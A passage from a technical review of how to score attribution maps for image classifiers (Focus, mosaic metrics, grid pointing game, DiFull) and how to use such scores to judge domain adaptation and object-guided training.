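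Tursun and colleagues scored two vision transformers and two convolutional networks, using Grad-CAM with an enhancement step on 4,598 photographs with outlined parts. The larger transformer had an error rate of 18.2% and a median part score of 0.63, and ResNet-50 had 20.1% and 0.61. The smaller transformer had 27.8% and 0.50, and VGG-16 had 28.4% and 0.39. The more accurate networks had higher part scores, which gives some support to the idea that localisation is related to quality. But there were only four networks, all trained on photographs from the same collection. The smaller transformer and VGG-16 also differ by 0.11 in part score despite having almost the same error rate, and it is unclear how much of that difference comes from what the networks use and how much from the way Grad-CAM works on each architecture.

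## Scoring maps with image mosaics when no object masks exist

The scores described so far need an object mask, which target-domain images often lack. Mosaic scores need only class labels, which are easier to get because measuring accuracy on the test images already requires them. Researchers put several images side by side, compute an attribution map for one class and calculate how much of the relevance falls on the images of that class.

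### The Focus score

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, combine four images into a two-by-two mosaic. Two of them show the target class, for example cats, and the other two come from other classes chosen at random. The positions are also random, and no image comes from the training set. Each image keeps the network's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, so the mosaic has 448 by 448. The user then requests a map for "cat" and calculates

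$$F = \frac{R_1^+ + R_2^+}{R_1^+ + R_2^+ + R_3^+ + R_4^+}$$

where $R_1^+$ and $R_2^+$ are the sums of positive relevance on the two cat images, and $R_3^+$ and $R_4^+$ are the sums on the other two. Negative relevance counts as zero. If the cat images have 5 and 3 and the others have 1 each, Focus is 0.8.

The mosaic score is mass accuracy for positive relevance, with two whole images in place of the object mask. Those images always fill half the mosaic, so the chance level is 0.5 however small the cats in them are. This is an advantage over mask-based scores, whose chance level depends on the size of the object.

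Focus doesn't measure where relevance falls within an image, so relevance on the sofa counts as much as relevance on the cat. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they doubt that the object is the only legitimate evidence. But it means Focus can't measure the share of the map that lies on the object, which premise 2 requires. A classifier that recognises soccer balls by the grass could score close to 1 as long as the other two images contain no grass.

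Arias-Duart and colleagues present Focus as an estimate of a map's reliability, which they define as the probability that a pixel drawn in proportion to its relevance belongs to the visual evidence for the class. They argue that Focus underestimates reliability, because evidence for one class can also appear in images of another. Focus can also overestimate reliability, because it counts relevance on a blank wall behind a cat as correct even if the wall is no evidence for cats.

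### Results on trained and randomised networks

To check that the Focus score depends on the classifier, Arias-Duart and colleagues compared a VGG16 trained to tell dogs from cats against a VGG16 with random weights. They used 2,812 mosaics with "cat" as the target class. Grad-CAM's mean Focus score was 0.94 on the trained network and 0.49 on the random one. In a further test with three architectures, randomising only the top layer lowered the mean to 0.5. An attribution method that only marked edges and high contrast would mark the dogs as well as the cats, so it could not get a high Focus score.

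Scores also depended on the layout. They tended to be higher when the two cat images were side by side than when they were on a diagonal, and highest when both cats were on top. Relevance that spills over an image's edge probably explains part of this, since every inner border separates a cat from a dog in a diagonal layout, but only half do in a side-by-side one. Arias-Duart and colleagues therefore randomised the positions in their main experiments.

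The ImageNet evaluation used 10,000 mosaics, ten for each class. The table gives mean Focus scores. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses a weighted combination of the positive gradients instead of a plain average of the gradients.

| Network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
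| VGG16 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

A higher Focus score doesn't imply a better classifier. Arias-Duart and colleagues observe that Focus seems to rise with accuracy overall, but that ResNet-18 scores higher than its accuracy would suggest. On ImageNet, it has a higher Focus score than VGG16 with every attribution method, despite being less accurate. AlexNet's accuracy was 0.58 on a dataset of indoor scenes and 0.36 on ImageNet, but its Focus scores with Grad-CAM were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.79.

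Part of ResNet-18's lead may come from the way Grad-CAM works. ResNet-18 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell of a channel, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. VGG16 has several fully connected layers after its convolutional layers, so the gradients differ between cells and averaging them discards information. This can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also score higher on ResNet-18. Researchers who test adaptation usually keep the architecture fixed, which avoids this problem.

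### Shared and missing evidence

The classifier itself can cause a low Focus score, so Arias-Duart and colleagues use low scores to look for biases in it. They build mosaics from only two classes, with two images of each, and find the pairs of classes with the lowest mean Focus. A person then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring mosaics for each pair and tries to work out what caused the low scores.

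One such pair on ImageNet was the peacock and the common iguana, with "peacock" as the target. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 marked the peacocks and Focus was 0.82. In another, Focus was 0.49 and some of the relevance fell on an iguana's head. Iguanas have a large round scale below the ear that resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feathers. This scale was hardly visible in the first mosaic. Arias-Duart and colleagues call this a shared bias, meaning that evidence for the target class also appears in images of another class. They suggest adding training images of peacocks without visible eyespots and of iguanas with visible scales.

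A missing bias is the opposite case, in which an image of the target class lacks the evidence the classifier relies on. The example comes from the indoor scenes, with "classroom" as the target class and "kindergarten" as the other. Focus was 0.85 when both classrooms were easy to recognise, but 0.60 in a mosaic where one classroom had no tables. The suggested remedy is to add training images of classrooms without tables.

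The peacock's eyespot is on the object, so an object mask would count all the relevance there as correct. The mosaic shows the weakness because the next cell contains an iguana, which also has a round spot. Mosaics can provide some evidence on premise 4, which masks of whole objects can't. But this only works if another class in the dataset has the same feature. If no other class had round spots, the classifier could rely entirely on them and still get a high score.

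### Counting negative relevance

Focus ignores negative relevance, although negative relevance on a dog can be a correct part of an explanation for "cat". Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, proposed treating relevance like the predictions of a classifier, so that the usual classification metrics apply. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the set of metrics and tested how consistent they are. They use four sums:

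- True positives (TP) are positive relevance on images of the target class.
- False positives (FP) are positive relevance on the other images.
- False negatives (FN) are negative relevance on images of the target class.
- True negatives (TN) are negative relevance on the other images.

The metrics use the absolute value of each sum. Precision, which is the Focus score, is TP/(TP + FP). Sensitivity is TP/(TP + FN), and specificity is TN/(TN + FP). Accuracy is the share of all relevance that is correct, (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Suppose the cat images have relevances of +8 (TP) and −2 (FN), and the other images have +4 (FP) and −6 (TN). Precision is then 0.67, sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.60, accuracy 0.70 and F1 0.73.

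Fresz and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for these metrics, which is correct for precision and accuracy. The chance levels of sensitivity, specificity and F1 depend on how much of the relevance is positive. If a share $q$ of the relevance is positive and its location is random, sensitivity is about $q$, specificity about $1-q$ and F1 about $2q/(1+2q)$. A map with no negative relevance has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 wherever the relevance lies, and its F1 score is 0.67 by chance. So sensitivity and F1, like the absolute version of the pixel ratio, can change under domain shift without any relevance moving from one image to another.

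In the experiments, B-cos networks, which produce attribution maps as part of their own computation, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because their maps contained hardly any negative relevance. No method did well on every metric. On ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-50, the best mean specificity was below 0.6.

### Testing the metrics with methods from psychometrics

Without knowing the right map, researchers can't check directly whether such a metric measures what it should. Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of personality or ability, and they distinguish validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to) from reliability (whether its results are consistent). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. Fresz and colleagues borrowed two reliability tests from psychology.

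The first treats each mosaic as a rater that ranks the attribution methods from best to worst. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean random rankings. For the precision of eight attribution methods on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. On the smaller VGG11, the corresponding values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. The ranking also depended on the network. LIME, which estimates relevance by hiding superpixels, had the best mean precision on ImageNet with ResNet-50 but only the fifth best with VGG11.

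Fresz and colleagues conclude that the new metrics are mostly more reliable than precision. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for the four methods that produce negative relevance, alpha was 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.61 for precision, but only 0.49 for specificity. I would not read much into the high alpha for sensitivity, because it was 0.98 on the mountain dogs, where the maps hardly separate the two breeds. The likely reason is that some methods always produce mostly positive relevance and therefore rank high on sensitivity consistently across mosaics.

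The second test checks whether different methods score low on the same mosaics. If a low score reflects something about the classifier and the image, Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings, should be high between methods. For the precision scores on cats and cars, most correlations were close to zero and the highest was 0.54. On the mountain dogs, some pairs of methods had correlations close to 1. Mean scores over many mosaics may still be informative, but a low score on one mosaic is weak evidence that the classifier used the wrong part of it, unless several methods agree.

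### The grid pointing game and disconnected cells

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced a similar score with a stricter layout, a three-by-three grid in which each class appears at most once. The score is the positive relevance in the target class's cell divided by the positive relevance in the whole grid. The chance level is 1/9, or 1/4 for a two-by-two grid. Later work calls this the grid pointing game, although it uses all the positive relevance and not just the peak. Böhle and colleagues choose the images that the network scores highest for their own class, because a map can only be expected to pick out an image that the network recognises when shown it alone.

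Relevance in the wrong cell of a mosaic may still be correct. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog in one grid. The network classifies each dog correctly when it is shown alone, but in the grid the features of one dog raise the score for the other breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be faithful.

Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity in a setting called DiFull. They pass each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The other three images then can't affect the output for the top left image, so any relevance assigned to them must be wrong. The researchers also put images of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells to test whether a method marks whatever looks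 like the class, even where it can't have influenced the output.

Grad-CAM fails this test because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid, so a channel that responds to dogs highlights both dogs. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass almost perfectly, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected image is zero. The results were similar in DiPart, a less artificial setting where each image has its own head but the convolutional layers can still carry some information across the borders.

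The Focus score can't detect when Grad-CAM highlights the wrong image of the target class. Each mosaic contains two images of that class, and the score counts relevance on either as correct. A high score therefore shows that Grad-CAM can separate cats from dogs, but not that it highlights the cat the network relied on.

Integrated Gradients does the opposite, scoring almost perfectly on DiFull but close to chance on ordinary grids. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that gradients from saturated regions may cause the low scores. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows that much of the problem comes from noise and the choice of layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM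 when applied at the same final layer. Blurring its pixel-level maps also helped, and on VGG19 the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM.

The blurring probably works because these scores discard negative relevance. Suppose the relevance in scattered pixels totals +60 and −40 across the two cat images, and +50 and −50 across the two dog images. Focus is 60/110 = 0.55. If blurring makes neighbouring values cancel before the negative ones are removed, only +20 remains, all of it on the cats, and Focus is 1. On VGG19, blurring also raised the rank correlation between the grid scores of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.3 to 0.78, so some of the disagreement between attribution methods may be removable noise.

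DiFull detects relevance that must be wrong but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether relevance inside the correct cell is in the right place. It also requires changing how the network processes the grid, so it tests the attribution method, not the classifier in normal use.

### Two assumptions

Focus relies on the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in images of that class than in other images, and the grid pointing game relies on a stricter version of it. The peacock and mountain dog examples show how this assumption can fail for evidence on the object, but it can also fail for evidence in the context. If a classifier recognises buses partly by the road, and the other images in the mosaic show trucks on roads, relevance will fall on the trucks' roads and lower the score. If the other images show aeroplanes in the sky, the same classifier can score well.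 Fresz and colleagues point out that a background found in every image of one class and in no others produces high scores even though the classifier is biased. The score therefore depends on which classes share the mosaic, so comparisons between classifiers should use the same mosaics.

The other assumption is that a mosaic is close enough to the training distribution for the network to behave normally. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that each quadrant is an unaltered image and only the borders are unusual, whereas hiding pixels creates patterns that were absent from training. This argument is reasonable for local features, but the whole input is still unusual because the network was trained on single photographs, not four at once.

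*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* reports that, on the mosaics of cats and cars, ResNet-50's top prediction was one of the two classes in 27% of cases and the other in 17.5%, so in more than half of the mosaics it was neither. Some of these predictions may have been close to correct, since ImageNet has several classes of cats and cars, and each correct class was among the top five predictions about three quarters of the time. Fresz and colleagues consider this good enough to assume that the network has learned the relevant features. Still, when the top prediction is neither class, a map for "tabby" explains a score that did not decide the network's answer. For a classifier trained on renderings, a mosaic of photographs is also unfamiliar in a second way, because every quadrant comes from the target domain.

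### Mosaics before and after adaptation

No published study appears to have used mosaics to compare a classifier before and after domain adaptation. Zunino and colleagues come closest, but they compared maps of single photographs. Before adaptation, their network mistook an aeroplane for a motorcycle, and this error would be a good test case. A researcher could build mosaics of motorcycles and aeroplanes, compute maps for "motorcycle" from both the original and adapted networks, and check whether less relevance falls on the aeroplanes after adaptation. The test would need no masks and could detect a change in which part of the object the network uses.

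Choosing the images would be difficult, however. The grid pointing game uses only images that the network classifies confidently, and a source-only model may have few of those in the target domain. If each network is scored on its own confident images, the two scores come from different photographs. If the researcher keeps only photographs that both networks classify confidently, the comparison leaves out the aeroplane and every other image on which adaptation corrected the answer. Using all the photographs avoids this selection, but the score may then rise simply because the adapted network recognises more of them.

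## Using the scores to judge domain adaptation

Suppose a team has trained a vehicle classifier on renderings and adapted it with unlabelled photographs. The team wants to know whether the adapted network relies more on the vehicles than the source-only model does. Comparing one localisation score from each network isn't enough, because the difference also depends on which photographs the team scores, which class the maps explain and how much the scores vary between training runs.

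### How to compare two networks

A sound comparison takes seven steps.

1. Collect target-domain photographs that neither network saw during training, with their labels and object masks.
2. Run the source-only model and the adapted model on the same photographs. If there are enough labelled photographs to train on, add a third network trained directly on the target domain.
3. Choose the attribution method, the layer, the baseline and the treatment of negative relevance in advance, and keep them the same for every network.
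4. Compute every map for the same class, normally the correct one.
5. Score all the photographs, including those that one or both networks get wrong.
6. For each photograph, subtract the source-only model's score from the adapted model's score. Report the average difference next to the two accuracies.
7. Repeat the comparison with several training runs of each network.

The choice of method and layer can change a map as much as retraining does. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) used seven methods from the Grad-CAM family to explain the same prediction by a single network, which marks the tip of a crack in a metal specimen. The seven maps differed considerably, and the choice of layer also affected them. Talies and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse for networks that label individual pixels than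 for classifiers. Still, a team that picks the layer after seeing the maps could probably find one that favours the adapted network.

The explained class matters when two networks give different answers. Suppose the first mistakes an aeroplane for a motorcycle and the second classifies it correctly. If the team explains each network's own answer, the first map shows the evidence for "motorcycle" and the second shows the evidence for "aeroplane". Those maps could differ even if they came from the same network, because a network that makes this mistake has some evidence for both classes. A map for the wrong answer can help explain the mistake, but it belongs in a separate analysis.

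If $s_i$ is the localisation score on photograph $i$, the average difference over $n$ photographs is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{adapted}} - s_i^{\text{source-only}}\right)$$

Subtracting the two networks' scores on each photograph removes much of the variation that comes from the photographs rather than the networks. Any network tends to get a high mass accuracy on a bus that fills the frame and a low one on a distant bus, but both networks are scored on the same bus. The chance level of mass accuracy is also the same for both maps, so it cancels. The team can estimate the uncertainty in the average difference by drawing many random samples of $n$ photographs from the set, with replacement, and recomputing the average each time.

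That estimate covers variation from the choice of photographs but not variation between training runs. Networks trained in the same way from different random starting points can behave very differently in a new domain. In one experiment by Talies and colleagues, ten networks that differed only in their starting point had a mean score of 0.67 under a strong shift, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If localisation varies even half as much, comparing one source-only model with one adapted model isn't enough to determine what adaptation does in general.

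The network trained on the target domain gives the scores a reference point. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) make this comparison for accuracy in *MADAN*. Their networks label every pixel of real street scenes, and they measure accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. A network trained on real scenes reached 62.6%. One trained only on images from the video game GTA reached 21.7%, and adaptation raised this to 38.7%, which closed 42% of the gap (17.0 of 40.9 points). For a second set of synthetic images, called SYNTHIA, adaptation raised the overlap from 18.5% to 29.2%, which closed 24% of the gap.

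The same calculation for localisation scores would show whether a higher score means that the adapted network is closer to one that has learned the target domain properly. If the network trained on photographs puts 55% of its relevance on the vehicle, an adapted network that puts 70% there has overshot and may be ignoring context that is useful in the target domain.

### What a selection of maps can hide

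Zunino and colleagues chose their before-and-after photographs because adaptation had corrected the classifier's answer. These images are a natural choice for illustrating what adaptation changed, but they leave out images the classifier got right both times, images it got wrong both times, and images it got wrong only after adaptation.

To see how much this can matter, take 1,000 photographs and the accuracies from *Generate To Adapt*, 40.2% before adaptation and 69.5% after. Suppose adaptation also made 30 correct answers wrong. The other group sizes follow from these figures, but the localisation scores in the table are invented.

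| Answer before → after adaptation | Photographs | Score before | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 372 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Wrong → right | 323 | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Right → wrong | 30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 275 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.51 | +0.06 |

A team that looked only at the corrected photographs would report an improvement of 0.25, about four times the true average. It would also miss the 275 photographs on which the adapted network is still wrong and its maps have become slightly worse.

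The table shows a second problem, which remains even when the team scores every photograph. In this example, the maps improve only where the answers improve, so the overall rise of 0.06 adds almost nothing to what the team already knew from the accuracies. The 372 photographs that both networks classify correctly are more informative. If the adapted network's maps lie more on the vehicles in these photographs too, adaptation has changed the evidence behind answers that stayed the same. Within this group, the team should compare photographs on which the two networks are about equally confident, because localisation scores rose with confidence on CLEVR-XAI.

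It isn't entirely clear which class the published maps explain. Zunino and colleagues write that the maps show the evidence for "the object's class", but they also say the metallic surface led the first network to predict "motorcycle". If the first map explains "motorcycle" and the second explains "aeroplane", part of the shift to the wings may come from the change in the class being explained. They didn't compute a localisation score for these maps. The comparison led them to the idea of training a network to focus on the object, which they tested with far more data.

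### Training a network to focus on the object

Zunino and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on about 25,000 photographs from COCO, which supplies an object mask for each. The photographs showed ten classes, mostly vehicles. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. One set of networks trained in the ordinary way. The guided networks received special treatment in every fifth epoch:

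1. For each training image, compute a Grad-CAM map for the correct class at the last convolutional block.
2. Find the peak of the map and check whether it lies on the object.
3. If it does, keep the activations wherever the map is above zero and set all the others to zero.
4. If it doesn't, keep the activations only where the object mask is, and set all the others to zero.
5. Let the network classify the image from the remaining activations, and update its weights as usual.

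In the fourth step, the network has to classify the image from features at the object's position, while in the other epochs it can use the whole image. The masks are needed only for training, so a guided network runs at normal speed after training. Zunino and colleagues warn against masking in every iteration because they expect the network would then ignore context completely, reducing accuracy in both the source and target domains.

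Guidance hardly changed accuracy on COCO's validation images, which was 61.87% for the ordinary networks and 62.04% for the guided ones. But it did change the maps. At the end of training, the guided network had the better-placed map on 1,321 of about 16,000 validation images, as measured by the pointing game.

The count of hits includes only correctly classified images. This matters little on COCO, where the accuracies are almost equal, but it would be misleading in the target domain. Suppose the peak lies on the object in 60% of both networks' maps, whether or not the image is classified correctly. With the accuracies from the example above, the source-only model would have 241 hits and the adapted model 417, although their maps are equally good. A study should therefore report how often the peak lies on the object across all images, or at least across the images that both networks classify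 correctly.

Next, Zunino and colleagues asked people to judge the maps. For each of the 1,321 images, ten crowd workers saw the guided and unguided maps side by side and chose the one that better explained the presence of the object. The guided map won on 887 images, or 81% of the 1,096 without a tie. But the pointing game had already selected all 1,321 images because the guided map was better placed, and the workers still preferred the unguided map or were tied on 434 of them, about a third. We don't know what people would have chosen on the other images, including any where the unguided map was better placed. The workers, who spent an average of 14 seconds on each pair, also couldn't know what either network had computed, so their votes show only which map looked more convincing.

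The test of generalisation used six domains that the networks had never seen: the renderings from Syn2Real, and clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches from DomainNet. The guided networks were more accurate in all six. The average relative gain was 2.56%, or about 1.3 percentage points, since the guided networks' mean accuracy over the six domains was 51.3%. Training on a different set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, gave a similar pattern.

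A gain of that size is sensitive to details of the method. Zunino and colleagues also tried masking after earlier blocks of the network. Depending on the block, average accuracy over the six domains ranged from 50.4% to 51.3%, a difference of almost a percentage point. Masking after the last block was best on average, but in only three of the six domains. On clip art, masking after the first block gave 63.9%, compared with 62.6% after the last. They chose the last block because it "performed best". If they judged this by accuracy in the same six domains, the reported gain is slightly too high.

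The study provides limited evidence for judging adaptation because it tests domain generalisation rather than domain adaptation. More importantly, Zunino and colleagues scored maps only on COCO photographs, and measured accuracy in the other six domains. Their result links better-placed maps in the source domain to better accuracy elsewhere. It doesn't test the usual check, which scores maps in the target domain.

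#### Data augmentation as a counterexample

The study also included networks trained with data augmentation, which randomly changes the sharpness, brightness, contrast and colours of the training images. Augmentation had no significant effect on where attribution fell in the images. If it improved accuracy in the new domains, a localisation score would not have reflected the improvement.

It seems likely that augmentation can improve accuracy on a new domain without changing localisation scores, though the evidence is incomplete. Zunino and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation improved accuracy on unseen domains, and they call it complementary to their own method. However, they show its effect on target accuracy only in a bar chart and give no numbers in the text. A network that learns to recognise a bus in any colour will probably cope better with paintings, even if it already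 relied on the bus before. Localisation scores can detect when a network switches from using the road to using the bus, but not when it switches from using the bus's colour to using its shape.

### Separating the maps of object and background

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, guide a network without object masks. They train two classifiers at once. The first predicts the label, for example the breed of a dog. The second predicts a confounder, a property that goes with the label in training but not in the test domain, such as the type of background. Both produce a Grad-CAM map for each training image, and the training penalises overlap between the two maps. In simplified notation, the quantity to minimise is

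$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confounder}} + \lambda_s\,S(\text{map}_{\text{label}}, \text{map}_{\text{confounder}})$$

The first two terms are the ordinary classification errors, $S$ measures the similarity of the maps, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weights. If the background classifier's map covers the beach, training pushes the breed classifier's map away from it. The method needs a background label for every training image, which takes less work to produce than a mask, but the team has to know in advance which shortcut to guard against.

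The hardest test used Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog images. Each breed appears with two kinds of background in training and with different ones in the test. The table gives accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of breed and background that the network classifies worst. GroupDRO is an established method that concentrates training on the worst group.

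| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| GroupDRO | 77.7 ± 2.2 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
| eX2L, mean absolute error | 82.2 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 81.4 ± 7.5 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 76.1 ± 4.5 | 54.1 ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 74.2 ± 6.6 | 46.1 ± 11.9 |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon distance | 60.8 ± 24.1 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

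The five versions of eX2L differ only in how they measure the similarity of the maps. Two clearly beat ordinary training on average, and three did worse. All five push the two maps apart, so this alone is evidently not enough to improve accuracy. Results also vary widely between runs. With ConvNeXt-Base, a more modern network, the best version's lead over GroupDRO in worst-group accuracy shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

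Medina and colleagues conclude from the Grad-CAM maps that the gains come from a change in what the network attends to. In the example maps they show, those for their network highlight the dog, while those for the baselines also highlight the background, but they don't report a localisation score for the whole test set. Such a score would have been especially useful here, because comparing it across the five versions could show whether the versions whose maps locate the object better are also more accurate.

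When training rewards a network for producing certain Grad-CAM maps, those maps can't show whether the network relies less on the background. It may do so, or it may have found a way to produce the same maps while still using the background. This problem also applies to the pointing-game results of Zunino and colleagues, although their method changes the activations directly and doesn't reward the map itself. An attribution method that wasn't used in training would be a better test.

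Medina and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on maps. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures where water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, they measured the distance between the network's internal features for the two backgrounds. It was 144 after ordinary training, 128 with GroupDRO and 20 with eX2L. This suggests that the network retained less information about the background, but it doesn't show that the maps recorded the change accurately.

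### Comparing maps on matched images

*Quantifying Fidelity* (2026) compares one network's maps on a real image and a synthetic copy of it, whereas the comparisons so far have been between networks. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues want to know when engineers can trust tests of a self-driving car on synthetic images. If the car turns left in both versions of a scene, but because of a pedestrian in the real one and a traffic sign in the synthetic one, the test has succeeded for the wrong reason.

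Safaei and colleagues' measure, Decisive Feature Fidelity, compares which regions of a real and a synthetic image decide the network's output. For each image, an algorithm looks for the smallest part that it has to replace with plausible content to change the output. It repeats the search with different random starting values and averages the results into a map. Safaei and colleagues reduce both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and take the mean squared difference between them. A result of 0 means that the same regions decided the output in both images.

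The data were 2,126 image pairs from KITTI, a set of drives recorded by car, and Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces the same drives in a simulator. There were three networks, one each for steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. On held-out test pairs, agreement between outputs was only weakly correlated with agreement between maps. The rank correlations were −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines, and only the first was clearly different from zero.

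Output error can fall while the distance between attribution maps grows. For one pair of images, Safaei and colleagues adjusted the synthetic image so that the drivable-area network would give the same output as on the real one. The output error fell by 74%, but the map distance rose by 16%. Including the map distance in the adjustment produced the same output error and limited the rise to 7%. Over all the held-out pairs, this second procedure reduced the map distance for each of the three networks, though only by 0.008 for lane lines.

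The vehicle has the same size and position in both images of a matched pair, so the team needs neither the object mask nor the correction for object size that the usual check requires. A team could also use the method to judge adaptation, which Safaei and colleagues didn't try. The team would compute the distance between the maps of each rendering and its matching photograph, first with the source-only model and then with the adapted one. A smaller distance after adaptation would mean that the network now treats the two domains more alike. The team should also measure the distance between two maps of the same image, made with different random starting values, to find out how much of the distance is noise.

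A small distance between two maps shows that the network is consistent, but not that it relies on the object. A network that recognised buses by the asphalt in both domains would get a perfect result, with both maps highlighting the road. Exactly matched image pairs are also rare. A simulator can produce them by copying a recorded drive, but Syn2Real's renderings have no matching photographs.

### Do better-placed maps cause the gain?

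Zunino and colleagues found better-placed maps and better accuracy in the same networks. The networks may generalise better because they now use the object, but switching off part of a network during training can improve generalisation whichever part it is. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off units at random for this purpose. The masking might therefore have helped even if the masks had been wrong.

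The results for different blocks give some reason to doubt that removing context is the main cause of the gain. Each position in the last block can draw on a large part of the image, so keeping only the object's position there still lets some context through. Masking after the first block removes context much more thoroughly, because all the later layers then receive only the object. If removing context were the main cause, masking after the first block should therefore be clearly better, but the average accuracy was 51.1% for the first block and 51.3% for the last. The amount of masking also mattered little. Masking in every fifteenth epoch, which meant only three epochs in total, still gave an average of 50.8%.

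A direct test is to guide some networks towards relevant regions and others towards irrelevant ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did this for visual question answering, in which a network answers written questions about a picture. Earlier methods had improved accuracy by guiding networks towards the regions that people consider important. Guiding them towards irrelevant regions improved it by a similar amount. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that accuracy rose mainly because the guidance kept the networks from overfitting to patterns in the questions, not because the networks used the picture better.

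Talies and colleagues ran a similar control on their crack-tip networks, which take as input the measured displacements on the metal's surface. Physical theory predicts where the stress around a crack tip is high, so they could define a relevant region without having people draw one. After 30 epochs of ordinary training, they trained for another 370 epochs with an added penalty for differences between the network's map and a chosen target map. Two target maps showed the high-stress region, one with a sharp edge and one with gradually fading values. Two others were deliberately misleading and highlighted one or two corners of the image. They trained ten networks with each target map and ten without guidance.

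There were no labels for the new domains, so Talies and colleagues measured reliability, the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected patch. On a moderately different dataset, all the groups scored 0.97 or 0.98. The table shows the results for a specimen that differed more. It also gives the error on held-out data from the original experiment and a measure of faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the parts of the input that the map marked as important and recorded how well the prediction held up. Lower values mean the map had identified parts the network needed.

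| Target map | Error, original experiment | Reliability, strong shift | Faithfulness before → after guidance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, sharp edge | 0.67 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High stress, fading | 0.67 | 0.67 ± 0.28 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.60 |

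In the original experiment, guidance towards the relevant region helped and guidance towards the corners made little difference. This is evidence that the location matters, contrary to the result from visual question answering. Under the strong shift, the evidence is much less clear. The target with the sharp edge gave the best result, but the fading target gave the worst, below both misleading ones. Talies and colleagues describe the physically guided networks as markedly more robust in this setting, but that is true only of those guided by the sharp-edged target. Networks guided by either physical target learned to focus on the high-stress region, so checking only where the maps focused would have given no reason to expect such different results.

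The control isn't perfect, because the networks followed the misleading targets less closely than the physical ones. The last column suggests why. When the training pushed the maps towards the corners, deleting the marked regions did less damage than before, so the networks had apparently learned to produce relevance in the corners without depending much on them for their predictions. Any check that uses the same kind of map as the training carries this risk, because the map can change more than the computation behind it.

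A result from Medina and colleagues also complicates the causal explanation. In one of their datasets, handwritten digits are red or green, and the colour correlates with the label in training but not in the test. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the network can't avoid the colour by shifting its map from the confounder to the object. Even so, the best version of eX2L reached 67.6% accuracy in the worst group, against 63.8% for GroupDRO. Medina and colleagues credit a stronger focus on the edges of the digits. They may be right, but an object mask wouldn't distinguish edge from interior, and the gain could also come from a general effect of the penalty.

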